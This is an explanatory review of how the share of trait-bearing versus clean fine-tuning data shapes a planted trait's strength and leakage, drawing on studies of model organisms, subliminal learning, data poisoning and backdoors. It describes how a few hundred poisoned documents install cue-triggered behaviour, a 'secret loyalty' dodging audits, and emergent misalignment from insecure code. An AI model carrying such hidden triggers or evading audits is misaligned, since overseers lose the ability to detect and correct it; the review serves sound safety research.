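# Mixing ratio of trait-bearing to clean examples and trait leakage

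## Trait strength, leakage and the mixing ratio

A language model can pick up a narrow trait from a few hundred or a few thousand training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model to favour Italian dishes whenever food comes up. The model then suggests cacio e pepe when a user wants a quick weeknight dinner, and puts Italian food first when asked to rank the world's cuisines. If a user asks about tax law, the model should ideally answer as it would have before the training. But the preference may appear there too, perhaps as a trattoria bill in an explanation of deductible business meals, or as an unrequested risotto recipe.

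Developers often mix the examples that show the trait with ordinary examples that don't. The proportion of the two, called the mixing ratio, can affect both how strongly the trait appears in answers about food and how often it leaks into answers on other topics, such as tax law. Adding more ordinary examples might confine the trait to food, as one might expect, but it might also weaken the trait everywhere, or remove it from the questions that testers usually ask and leave it intact on others.

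A trait-bearing example is a training example whose answer either shows the trait or comes from a source chosen to induce it. A clean example's answer does neither. The mixing ratio is the percentage of all training examples that are trait-bearing, so equal numbers of trait-bearing and clean examples give a ratio of 50%. The target context is the set of prompts where the developer wants the model to show the trait, such as questions about food.

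### How training installs a trait, and why it spreads

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on pairs of a prompt and a written answer. For each pair, it measures the probability the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, then adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. The prompt serves only as context. For example, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compute the loss, the quantity that training reduces, on the answer alone in *How to Train Your Model Organism*.

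If every training prompt is about food, the loss doesn't measure how the model handles tax law. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) call this underspecification. Most of the model's behaviour never enters the loss, so it can drift in ways that broader training would have penalised. They also suspect that narrow data makes the model's internal representations give too much weight to the training topic. Slocum had seen something similar when implanting false facts in models, which sometimes mentioned those facts in loosely related contexts. After a new round of training that mixed in generic data, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is roughly the result a developer hopes for from clean examples.

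Many of the experiments on this subject don't change all of a model's weights. They use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, which freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and train a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ have only $r$ columns and $r$ rows respectively, where $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights of its own. It also found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, given a suitable learning rate. But it compared loss, and two methods with equal loss on the training task may not spread a trait equally outside it.

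A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known trait so that they can study it. Because they planted the trait, they know what a test should detect. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built a set of these, including models that prefer Italian food and models that bring up submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military.

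*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaves harmfully on questions unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of the article, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o produced insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a particular set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

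An inoculation prompt is an instruction added to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, so that the model learns to show the trait only when given the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. When they tested the model without that instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

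Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told one model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on the lists. The second model's preference for owls rose. Transfer generally failed when the two models did not start from the same base model. Because readers could not detect the trait in the lists, the definition of a trait-bearing example has to include the source of the answer as well as its content.

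Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced it with full fine-tuning of Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, although in most of those runs the trait faded in later passes through the data. The effect therefore seems fragile, but calling it an artifact of LoRA seems too strong.

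### Measuring the target rate and the leakage rate

The target rate is the share of answers in the target context that show the trait. The leakage rate is the share of answers outside it that do. Wang and colleagues write the target rate of a model $M$ as an average over prompts $x$ from the target context:

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}}\left[\mathbf{1}\{M(x) \text{ shows the trait}\}\right]$$

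The bracket equals 1 when the answer shows the trait and 0 when it doesn't. The leakage rate has the same form, but uses prompts from outside $\mathcal{D}_{\text{target}}$, so its value depends on which outside prompts are chosen. Wang and colleagues use prompts from which they have removed the feature that should trigger the trait, while others use general conversation, so the resulting rates are not interchangeable.

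Researchers often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer shows the trait according to a written criterion. Szablewski and colleagues gave each Italian-food model 435 food prompts kept out of training and 1,000 general prompts. Their judge counted an answer if it made Italian cooking its central recommendation or ranked it above other cuisines, but not if it only mentioned an Italian ingredient in passing. On labelled answers, the judge's accuracy was 88.6% for the Italian-food models and 99.2% for models with false beliefs about baking cakes. The gap is understandable because the judge can identify a false belief from a specific detail such as "450°F", whereas identifying a preference depends partly on emphasis.

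Counting keywords requires no judge and takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. Nief and colleagues asked models trained only on number lists 50 questions, with 100 answers to each, and recorded how often the answers contained a word such as "cat". The method suits a favourite animal better than a favourite cuisine, because a count of "pizza" would include complaints about pizza and miss answers that name other Italian dishes. It also needs a baseline, because Clarke and colleagues found that, before training, their model already named the owl at different rates depending on which person's name was in the prompt. They therefore subtracted the rate before training, and then subtracted the average rise on prompts with other names.

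A cue, which many papers call a trigger, is a name, topic or format in the prompt that marks the trait-bearing examples in training and should switch the trait on. Researchers can test its effect by asking the same question with and without it. In the main experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the trait was answering in German and the cue was the name Michael. They asked each of ten everyday questions, such as a request for a short story, five times with Michael's name, with each of four other names and with no name. Wang and colleagues did something similar with medical cases, editing only the patient's sex, age or race. Because the rest of the question stays the same, a difference in the answers suggests that the cue caused it.

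Leakage rates are often small, so estimates of them are noisy. With 1,000 outside prompts and one answer to each, a rate of 1% means that ten answers showed the trait, and its standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. That sample is easily large enough to distinguish 10% from 1%, but barely large enough to distinguish 1% from 0.3%, the range where many of the Italian-food models fall.

### Adding, replacing and repeating

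Experiments that change the mixing ratio can differ considerably in how they alter training. Suppose a developer trains on 5,000 trait-bearing examples for ten epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128. Each batch produces one training step, or weight update, so an epoch takes 40 steps and the whole run takes 400. The developer now wants to lower the trait-bearing share from 100% to 4.8%, or one example in 21.

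One way to get 20 clean examples for each trait-bearing one is to keep the 5,000 trait-bearing examples and add 100,000 clean ones. Another is to hold the total at 5,000 and replace all but 238 of the trait-bearing examples with clean ones. A developer short of clean data might instead write 5,000 clean examples and include each one 20 times.

| Training set | Trait-bearing examples | Different clean examples | Trait-bearing share | Training steps | Showings of trait-bearing examples |
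|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-bearing only | 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 400 | 50,000 |
| Clean examples added | 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 8,210 | 50,000 |
| Trait-bearing examples replaced | 238 | 4,762 | 4.8% | 400 | 2,380 |
| Small clean set repeated | 5,000 | 5,000 (20 copies each) | 4.8% | 8,210 | 50,000 |

All three mixtures have the same ratio, and there is no reason to expect the same model from them.

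Adding 100,000 clean examples to the 5,000 trait-bearing ones makes the run about twenty times longer, and the average batch holds six trait-bearing examples instead of 128. If the trait then grows or shrinks, the cause could be the extra steps rather than the clean examples. The row for this mixture comes from a real experiment by Clarke and colleagues, who checked for this by training on the trait-bearing examples alone for the same 8,210 steps, or about 210 passes through them. They ran this control only for the largest mixture, so the intermediate mixtures have no such check.

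Replacement keeps the number of training steps constant but reduces the number of trait-bearing examples. A lower target rate may then mean that the clean examples counteracted the trait, or only that 238 examples are too few to teach it. Training on the 238 alone would help separate these explanations. Clarke and colleagues found that the same trait-bearing share could produce a strong trait in a large training set and none in a small one, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the counts.

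When examples are repeated, the mixing ratio depends on how they are counted. In the last row, trait-bearing examples make up 4.8% of what the model sees during training but 50% of the distinct examples. The model sees each clean example 200 times, so it may memorise it, and it sees a much narrower range of ordinary prompts than 100,000 fresh examples would offer. Repetition can also be accidental. Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that about 36% of the chat dataset they had used for mixing consisted of duplicates.

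Some evidence suggests that repetition is harmless when the set is large. Clarke and colleagues compared ten passes over 5,000 trait-bearing and 100,000 clean examples with a single pass over ten times as many of each, at almost the same number of steps. The model answered Michael in German 72% and 77% of the time in two sets of repeated runs, and 84% of the time in the single-pass runs. But even the repeated runs used 100,000 different clean examples, so the comparison provides little evidence about repetition when a developer has only a few hundred.

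### What kind of clean example

The content of the clean examples matters too. If a model is trained only on food questions with Italian answers, several rules fit the data equally well. The model could favour Italian things always, whenever it makes a recommendation, whenever a food word appears, or only when somebody wants something to eat. The developer intends the last rule. A network may not learn an explicit rule, but listing the possible rules shows which of them a given clean example contradicts.

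Unrelated chat, meaning general questions with ordinary answers, such as a poem, a Python function or the tax question, contradicts the idea that the trait always applies. Szablewski and colleagues mixed such chat into their Italian-food training at 50%, as did Wang and colleagues with their medical models. It is easy to get and isn't specific to recommendations. An uncurated chat dataset may also contain some food questions with ordinary answers. Those contradict the trait itself and could lower the target rate directly, so it is worth searching for them before attributing a drop to dilution.

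Contrastive clean examples closely match the trait-bearing ones in task and form but lack the cue, so they contradict "whenever it makes a recommendation". For the Italian model, these might be requests for a film or a hotel, in the same style and length as the food requests, with answers that show no fondness for Italy. In the German experiment, they were number lists for users with other names or no name. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. It also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, which allows a comparison between clean data of the same form as the trait-bearing data and clean data of a different form.

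Near misses are examples that contain part of the cue but still get an ordinary answer, such as questions about claiming restaurant meals against tax or sharpening kitchen knives. They are meant to contradict the rule that the trait appears whenever a food word does. Clarke and colleagues point to a precedent in research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker ties to a secret phrase. Attackers add examples that pair a fragment of the phrase with normal behaviour, so that only the full phrase triggers the hidden behaviour.

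The same clean example can fall into different categories depending on how the cue is defined. A safe recipe for roast chicken is the same task without the cue if the cue is fish, but a near miss if the cue is fish recipes. The features that clean examples share with the trait-bearing ones are what matter, and a study that describes its clean examples only as "benign data" doesn't report them.

### Telling weakening from confinement

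Suppose that training on trait-bearing examples alone gives a target rate of 80% and a leakage rate of 10%. (These numbers are illustrative; real Italian-food models have shown a much milder preference.) The developer then adds clean examples, and the rates fall to 40% and 5%. This is an example of weakening, where the target and leakage rates fall by about the same proportion. The leakage rate is still one-eighth of the target rate, so the trait is no better targeted than before.

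If the rates instead become 78% and 1%, leakage has fallen by nine tenths while the preference over dinner has hardly changed, which looks like confinement. For results between these extremes, we can roughly compare the proportional falls in the two rates. If the target rate dropped from 80% to 60%, weakening alone would bring leakage from 10% to 7.5%, so a measured leakage of 2% would mean that the clean examples had selectively reduced leakage.

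The yardstick has two limits. First, models often show some of the trait before fine-tuning. The small OLMo model that Szablewski and colleagues started from mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its answers on military subjects. Only the rise above such a baseline can be attributed to fine-tuning. Second, the same drop in odds shrinks a high percentage proportionally less than a low one. Going from 80% to 40% is a sixfold drop in odds, and the same drop would take a leakage rate of 10% to about 1.8%. A general weakening of the trait could therefore look mildly selective in percentages. The fall to 78% and 1% is clearly selective on either scale, but a fall to 40% and 2% might not mean much.

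Even a target rate of 78% with 1% leakage is a provisional result, because the leakage rate depends on which outside prompts the tester used. General questions about tax or poetry look nothing like the training data. A tester should also try prompts outside the target context that share features with the trait-bearing examples, such as a request for weekend plans in the same one-line style, or the tax question with a restaurant in it. The trait is confined only if leakage is low on these prompts too and the target rate still holds. If leakage on them is still around 10%, the clean examples have suppressed the trait only on prompts unlike the training data. Dubiński and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-4o after training on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question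 specified the maritime industry.

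## How the ratio sets trait strength in the target context

Suppose a developer has 1,000 food questions with Italian answers and adds 1,000 clean examples, for a mixing ratio of 50%. The target rate, which is how often the model still recommends Italian food when someone asks what to cook, depends mostly on what the clean examples are about. If they are also food questions, with French, Thai and other answers, the model learns other answers to the same kind of question, and the target rate should settle near 50%. If they are questions about tax and poetry, they don't contradict the Italian answers, and the target rate may hardly change.

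### Clean examples inside the target context

Take a set of food questions in which a share $f$ of the answers show the trait, and suppose that nothing in a question predicts which kind of answer it gets. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives a trait-bearing answer. The probability of any particular answer is the probability of its kind multiplied by the probability of that answer given its kind. The training loss therefore splits into two parts, and the part that concerns the trait averages

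$$L(p) = -f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p)$$

per example. Its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = -\frac{f}{p}+\frac{1-f}{1-p}$$

which is zero only at $p=f$. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this point is the minimum. With enough training, the model should show the trait about as often as the training answers do.

For example, suppose six of ten dinner questions have Italian answers and four don't. At $p=0.6$ the average loss is 0.67. A model that gives Italian answers a higher probability, $p=0.9$, has a loss of 0.98 because it gives too little probability to the other four answers, and at $p=1$ the loss is infinite.

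Here $f$ is the trait-bearing share of examples within the target context, which can be very different from the mixing ratio. Suppose the developer mixes 5,000 Italian food examples with 100,000 examples of general chat, and 1% of the chat is food questions with ordinary answers. The mixing ratio is 4.8%, but among food questions the trait-bearing share is 5,000 out of 6,000, so the optimum is 83%. If 5% of the chat is about food, the optimum drops to 50%.

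The prediction fails if the model can learn to distinguish the questions that get clean answers. If all the clean food examples are about breakfast, the model can learn to suggest Italian food for dinner and ordinary food for breakfast, and then neither meal's rate of Italian answers will be near the average. The prediction also assumes that testers sample answers in proportion to their probability. If they always take the most probable token, and the first word settles the cuisine, they will get Italian food every time when $p$ is 0.6 and never when it is 0.4.

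### Clean examples outside the target context

Now let the clean examples be about other subjects. The model has one probability of showing the trait on food questions, $p_T$, and another on everything else, $p_O$. The loss becomes

$$L(p_T,p_O) = -f\log p_T-(1-f)\log(1-p_O)$$

Each probability appears in only one term, so the loss is lowest at $p_T=1$ and $p_O=0$ for any share between 0 and 1. Making the trait-bearing examples rarer reduces the weight of the first term without moving its minimum.

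Training usually stops before it reaches that minimum, however, so the share can still matter through exposure, the number of times the model sees a trait-bearing example. A very simple model of training shows how. Let $z=\log\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}$ be the log-odds of an Italian answer, and let each showing of a trait-bearing example raise $z$ by $\eta(1-p_T)$. This is a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the loss for that example. Early showings move the model a lot and later ones progressively less. After $n$ showings, starting from $z_0$,

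$$z+e^{z} \approx z_0+e^{z_0}+\eta n$$

The share $f$ doesn't appear in this equation at all, only the count $n$.

Suppose the model starts with a 5% chance of an Italian answer, and 1,000 showings bring it to 90%. The equation then gives 75% after 500 showings and 16% after 100. The table compares these figures with the optimum when the clean examples are also food questions.

| Trait-bearing share | Clean examples about food, long training | Clean examples on other topics, added to 1,000 trait-bearing ones | Clean examples on other topics, replacing trait-bearing ones in a total of 1,000 |
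|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 16% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how ambiguous replacement experiments can be. At a 10% share, the predicted target rate is 10% under direct competition and 16% under a shortage of examples. If the developer instead keeps all the trait-bearing examples and adds clean ones, the predictions are 10% and 90%.

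The equation leaves out interference, meaning any effect of the clean examples on weights the trait depends on. If the model uses some of the same weights for food and tax questions, training on a tax answer with no Italian content weakens the trait in both contexts. In the simple model, this effect is proportional to $(1-f)p_O$, so it fades as the model stops showing the trait on tax questions. Once leakage is close to zero, adding another 100,000 tax questions has almost no further effect. The effect of clean answers to food questions is proportional to $(1-f)p_T$, which stays large as long as the trait is strong on food questions.

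Real networks are more complicated than this, because clean examples also teach the model other things, and those updates may disturb the trait as a side effect. If the model can't tell the two contexts apart at all, then $p_T=p_O$, and the optimum returns to $f$.

### Backdoor dilution: replacing answers under the same instruction

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) contains the best available test of direct competition. It uses inoculation prompts, so the target context is an instruction rather than a subject. In one setup, the instruction is to write every response in capital letters, and the trait is writing in capitals.

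The experiments covered six such setups on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The traits were capital letters, flattery, poetic style, and dangerous or harmful advice on extreme sports, money and medicine. Each user request had a pair of answers, one with the trait and one without it. Both answers also showed a second, wanted trait, such as writing in French.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave each training run about 5,000 training positions (places in the training sequence, so a repeated example fills several). Three quarters of them carried the instruction, and the rest were clean examples under other prompts. To test what they call backdoor dilution, they replaced 0%, 5%, 25% or 50% of the trait-bearing answers under the instruction with their clean counterparts. They kept the requests, the instruction, the other quarter of the data and the length of training the same. They trained each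 version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 50 new questions.

| Answers replaced | Trait-bearing share under the instruction | Trait-bearing share overall | Mean trait score under five kinds of other prompt (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75.0% | 22.9 |
| 5% | 95% | 71.2% | 21.8 |
| 25% | 75% | 56.2% | 21.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 20.2 |

Under the instruction, the trait weakened in all six setups. On average it fell roughly in proportion to the share of trait-bearing answers that remained, so replacing half of the answers removed about half of the trait, which is close to what $p=f$ predicts. The wanted trait rose from 97.0 to 98.4, on a scale where 100 is the level of a model trained only on clean answers.

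The agreement is closer for the average than for individual setups. An earlier post by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, also called *Don't Inoculate Everything*, covered five of the six setups and reported that the trait did not fall steadily in all of them. The experiment didn't test shares below 50%, so it can't show whether the trait would keep tracking the share down to 10% or 1%.

Reduced exposure could also explain the effect, because replacing half of the trait-bearing answers cuts their number from about 3,750 to 1,875. This seems unlikely to account for most of the effect. With that many examples, a trait should be near its ceiling, where halving the count lowers the target rate relatively little (from 90% to 75% in the table above). The instruction also explicitly requests the trait, which should help elicit it even from a model trained on fewer trait-bearing examples. Training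 on the remaining 1,875 without the clean replacements would show how much of the effect comes from reduced exposure.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reverse test, where they put trait-bearing answers under the other prompts instead. The mean trait score under those prompts increased from 22.4 to 58.9 as the share of distinct examples they switched rose from 0% to 50%.

These results are averages of graded scores, so they don't show how the trait is distributed across answers. The derivation predicts that at a 50% share the model will write half of its answers in capitals and half normally. A model that capitalized half of the letters in every answer would get the same average, and for a trait like poetic style, a uniformly milder version seems possible. These outcomes are different for a user, and a developer who wants a mild preference for Italian food may be happy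 with a model that mentions it as one good option, but less happy with one that recommends only Italian food in half of its answers.

Dilution is also a poor way to confine a trait, because clean examples in the target context mostly weakened the trait there. Replacing half of the answers with clean ones cut the trait under the instruction by about half, but lowered the average score under the other prompts by only about an eighth. Some of the remaining score under those prompts may have been there before fine-tuning, so the comparison is rough.

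### The number of trait-bearing examples or their share

When the clean examples are outside the target context, the simple model predicts that the number of trait-bearing examples matters but their share mostly doesn't. The largest test of this prediction comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into someone else's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The phrase is the cue, and the clean examples are ordinary web text.

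The experiment used models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, each trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the usual ratio for using computing power efficiently. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 trait-bearing documents. The models did not learn the behaviour from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

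Larger models may learn more from each example, which could cancel out a real effect of the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues partly dealt with this by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. At a given model size, changing the amount of clean text made little difference.

Their fine-tuning experiments more closely resemble the situation of a developer with an Italian-food dataset. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a cue followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the cue worked, which depended mainly on the number of trait-bearing examples. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

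The clean data in this experiment included contrastive examples, which are harmful requests that lack the cue and that the model should refuse. Their number always matched the number of trait-bearing examples, so only the number of harmless instructions varied independently. The result therefore shows that unrelated examples barely dilute a cue-bound trait, but it shows much less about the effect of adding more contrastive examples.

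Souly and colleagues also varied the density of trait-bearing examples within batches. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a cue, with trait-bearing examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained any. At higher densities, the model needed more trait-bearing examples to learn the switch. The researchers suspect it needs a certain number of successive updates that include the trait, so fifty examples in one batch have less effect than fifty spread over several. If so, a low share of trait-bearing examples can be a slight advantage when their number is fixed, because the clean examples spread them over more updates.

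Training on clean data afterwards did weaken the trait. Once the model had learned to switch languages almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the behaviour slowly faded. None of that text contained the cue, so this looks like interference. How quickly the trait faded depended on how they had first mixed the data, but they declined to say why because they had only three such comparisons.

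Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a more complex conditional trait in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They held the number of exposures roughly constant while reducing the trait-bearing share from 12.5% to 3.125%, and the target rate stayed between 55.5% and 64.5%.

However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Phantom Transfer* for a planted preference without a cue. Training on 2,000 trait-bearing examples with 3,000 clean ones had as much effect as training on 4,000 with 6,000. The two findings may be compatible. Without a cue, the model has little information about which prompts should get which kind of answer, so something like the single-probability case applies. The optimum in that case depends on the share of trait-bearing examples, so doubling both kinds doesn't change it. With a rare phrase as the cue, the model can separate the two kinds almost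 perfectly, and the clean examples provide little information about what should follow the phrase.

If this explanation is right, whether the number or the share of trait-bearing examples sets trait strength depends partly on how easily a model can recognise the target context. Food questions probably fall in between. They are easy to tell from tax questions, but they have no single phrase in common, and some prompts, such as one about planning a birthday party, are only partly about food. Some cue-bound traits fit neither rule. For example, the German-speaking trait that Clarke and colleagues tied to the name Michael rose and then fell as its share changed.

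### Planted preferences at different doses

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured a different kind of trait from gibberish or language switching, a preference for one named company over another. The pairs were Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company on grounds such as comfort, safety or cost. They used 40 of these for training and 20 for testing.

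One study trained models of five sizes from scratch on about 40 tokens of web text per weight. Trait-bearing text, which planted a preference for one company, made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The test was whether a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the company names swapped. Models trained without the planted text favoured the company 52% to 55% of the time.

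The table gives the rise above those baselines in percentage points. The numbers in brackets are approximate counts of trait-bearing tokens, in millions, calculated from the size of each training set.

| Model size (weights) | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 (0.03) | +9.5 (0.26) | +18.6 (2.6) |
| 150 million | +4.7 (0.06) | +16.0 (0.6) | +20.1 (6) |
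| 260 million | +6.5 (0.10) | +15.1 (1.0) | +19.6 (10) |
| 709 million | +11.1 (0.28) | +17.6 (2.8) | +20.7 (28) |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 (0.52) | +18.7 (5.2) | +19.0 (52) |

A higher share of trait-bearing data generally strengthened the preference, but the number of trait-bearing tokens predicts the increase much better than the share alone. At a share of 0.001%, the preference rose nearly four times as much in the largest model as in the smallest. The 65-million-weight model at 0.01% and the 709-million-weight model at 0.001% trained on about the same number of trait-bearing tokens, and their preferences rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the shares differed tenfold. With ten times as many trait-bearing tokens, the same two models' preferences rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Model size also differs within these pairs, so they don't isolate the effect of token count, but the results fit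 an explanation based on token count well.

The preference levelled off at roughly 70% to 74%, well short of the 100% that would minimise the loss if the clean text were irrelevant. One possible reason is that the web text presumably contains some ordinary comparisons of Citroen and Renault, which are clean examples inside the target context. Another is that the trait-bearing text repeated the same 40 questions and answers many times, and a model can memorise those without applying the preference to new questions. The score compares probabilities, so 73% doesn't mean that 73% of written answers would recommend a Citroen.

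Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on clean chat and safety examples. Much of the preference disappeared, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the rise shrank from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. In the largest model, the rises at the three doses ended up almost the same, at 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. As with the German switch, training on clean data afterward weakened the trait, which mixing in far more clean data had not done.

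*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower behaviour, in which fine-tuned models work a chosen place, person, animal or year into poems and stories. The target rate measures how often a model names the chosen item, not whether it prefers it. The fine-tuning data combined 10 trait-bearing examples with 1,000 clean ones from 20 other tasks. Trait-bearing examples were therefore only about 1% of the data, but the target rate on poems averaged 38.8% across 12 models and reached 91.5% for the strongest combination of model and trait.

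Their dose series has only two points. They compared 10 trait-bearing examples with 20, using Alibaba's open 7-billion-weight Qwen model and stories built around given facts. The target rate rose in seven of eight versions of the trait, and the average over all eight roughly doubled, from 6.9% to 14.3%. The changes were very uneven: a version that repeated a particular person's name rose from 4.8% to 28.6%, while one that mentioned a particular country once fell from 19.6% to 9.0%, though the fall may just be noise from the choice of examples. Doubling the number of trait-bearing examples also almost exactly doubled their share, so the series shows that dose matters but not whether number or share is the right measure of it.

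*PoisonForge* gives better evidence that the number of examples is a crude measure of exposure. With 10 examples throughout, mentioning a fixed name or term five times in each training answer gave an average target rate of 57.7%, against 26.0% for a single mention. With one mention, lengthening the answers from about 100 words to about 1,000 cut the rate from 33.7% to 11.4%. The loss covers every token of the answer, so a single name in a long story is a small part of what the model learns from it. For an Italian-food model, an answer that is about Italian food throughout probably counts for more than a long cooking guide that mentions risotto only near the end.

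The training method changed the results even more. In a comparison on three models with the same small dose, LoRA gave an average target rate of 43.1% and full fine-tuning gave 4.7%. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the signal over too many weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and in the simple model a larger step size has the same effect as more showings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

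## When preference and leakage appear during training

A ratio study often trains one model at each mixing ratio for the same number of passes through the data, then tests each model once at the end. But the target rate and the leakage rate follow separate curves during training. If changing the ratio also changes how many trait-bearing examples a model has seen, the study tests its models at different points on those curves. Suppose a preference for Italian food develops early and leaks into tax questions only later. A model that has seen a quarter as many trait-bearing examples could then have most of the preference and hardly any of the leakage, even if the clean examples did nothing to reduce leakage.

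Most of the evidence on how the two curves behave comes from training without any clean examples.

### A preference for owls, step by step

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tracked both rates while a model acquired a preference, because they needed models with hidden preferences to test a detection method. They told one copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the teacher, to name the owl whenever someone asked for its favourite animal. A second copy, the student, had no such instruction. It continued short sequences of numbers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This is a form of subliminal learning, with a mixing ratio of 100%. They repeated the experiment with a preference for Fanta.

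During training, the student answered 50 questions on the topic and 60 introspective questions on unrelated subjects, and answers containing "owl" or "Fanta" were counted. The preference, measured on the topical questions, rose steadily while leakage, measured on the unrelated ones, stayed near zero. The owl model selected from this interval came from step 24, after about 1,500 prompts, and the Fanta model from step 36, after about 2,300. The selected Fanta model named the drink in half of its answers to the topical questions.

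According to the paper's appendix, leakage rises later, once the model has changed enough to affect unrelated answers. But the caption to the plotted curves describes leakage as near zero throughout training. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a period of clear preference and little visible leakage, but weak evidence about when that period ends.

Sixty questions are also too few to measure low leakage rates well. If each question got one answer, a model with a true leakage rate of 3% would show no leakage about one time in six. At 1%, the highest rate that Szablewski and colleagues found in any of their trained models, it would show none more than half the time.

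### Why the preference might come first

Talaei and colleagues explain the order by how training changes the model's probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a possible next token $y$, they define the shift

$$\Delta(y,x)=\log \pi_B(y\mid x)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)+\text{const}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi_B$ the model after it. These shifts form a large table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. They assume that the table is the sum of two parts:

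$$\Delta=\Delta_{\text{bias}}+\Delta_{\text{res}}$$

The first part is the preference, which is assumed to be coherent and low-rank: a few patterns, such as "owl-related tokens go up", account for nearly all of it, and only their strength varies from prompt to prompt. The second part is everything else that training changed, spread thinly over many patterns. On this account, the preference builds up quickly because it is concentrated, while leakage appears only once the shift is large enough to make owls show up in answers about other topics.

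They tested part of this on the owl model. The eight strongest patterns contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related tokens, but only 51% of the total change. When the teacher's instruction described an owl without naming it, the figures were 80% and 42%. The preference therefore seems to be concentrated, but each figure comes from a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so it can't show that the preference became concentrated before the other changes happened. Their theory also offers a second reason for low leakage. The diffuse changes make owls less likely on unrelated prompts, which masks the preference. The curves don't show whether the preference is masked in this way or the shift is too small to show.

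A simpler explanation needs no low-rank structure. Suppose that before training the model names an owl in 5% of answers about animals and 0.01% of other answers, and that training multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere. When the odds have risen 20-fold, the rates are 51% and 0.2%. When they have risen 400-fold, the rates are about 95% and 4%. The underlying change is equal and simultaneous in both contexts, yet anybody counting owls would see the preference first and the leakage much later. (These numbers are invented.)

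Some evidence suggests that leakage can begin well before it shows up in text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports both probabilities and finished answers for models trained on insecure code. The first training step already shifted probabilities towards broadly misaligned continuations, more strongly than the first step on the same code presented as educational. By step 20, the pattern of these shifts across question types had settled. After 375 steps, however, judges of the written answers did not find the expected difference between the two kinds of training. They rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

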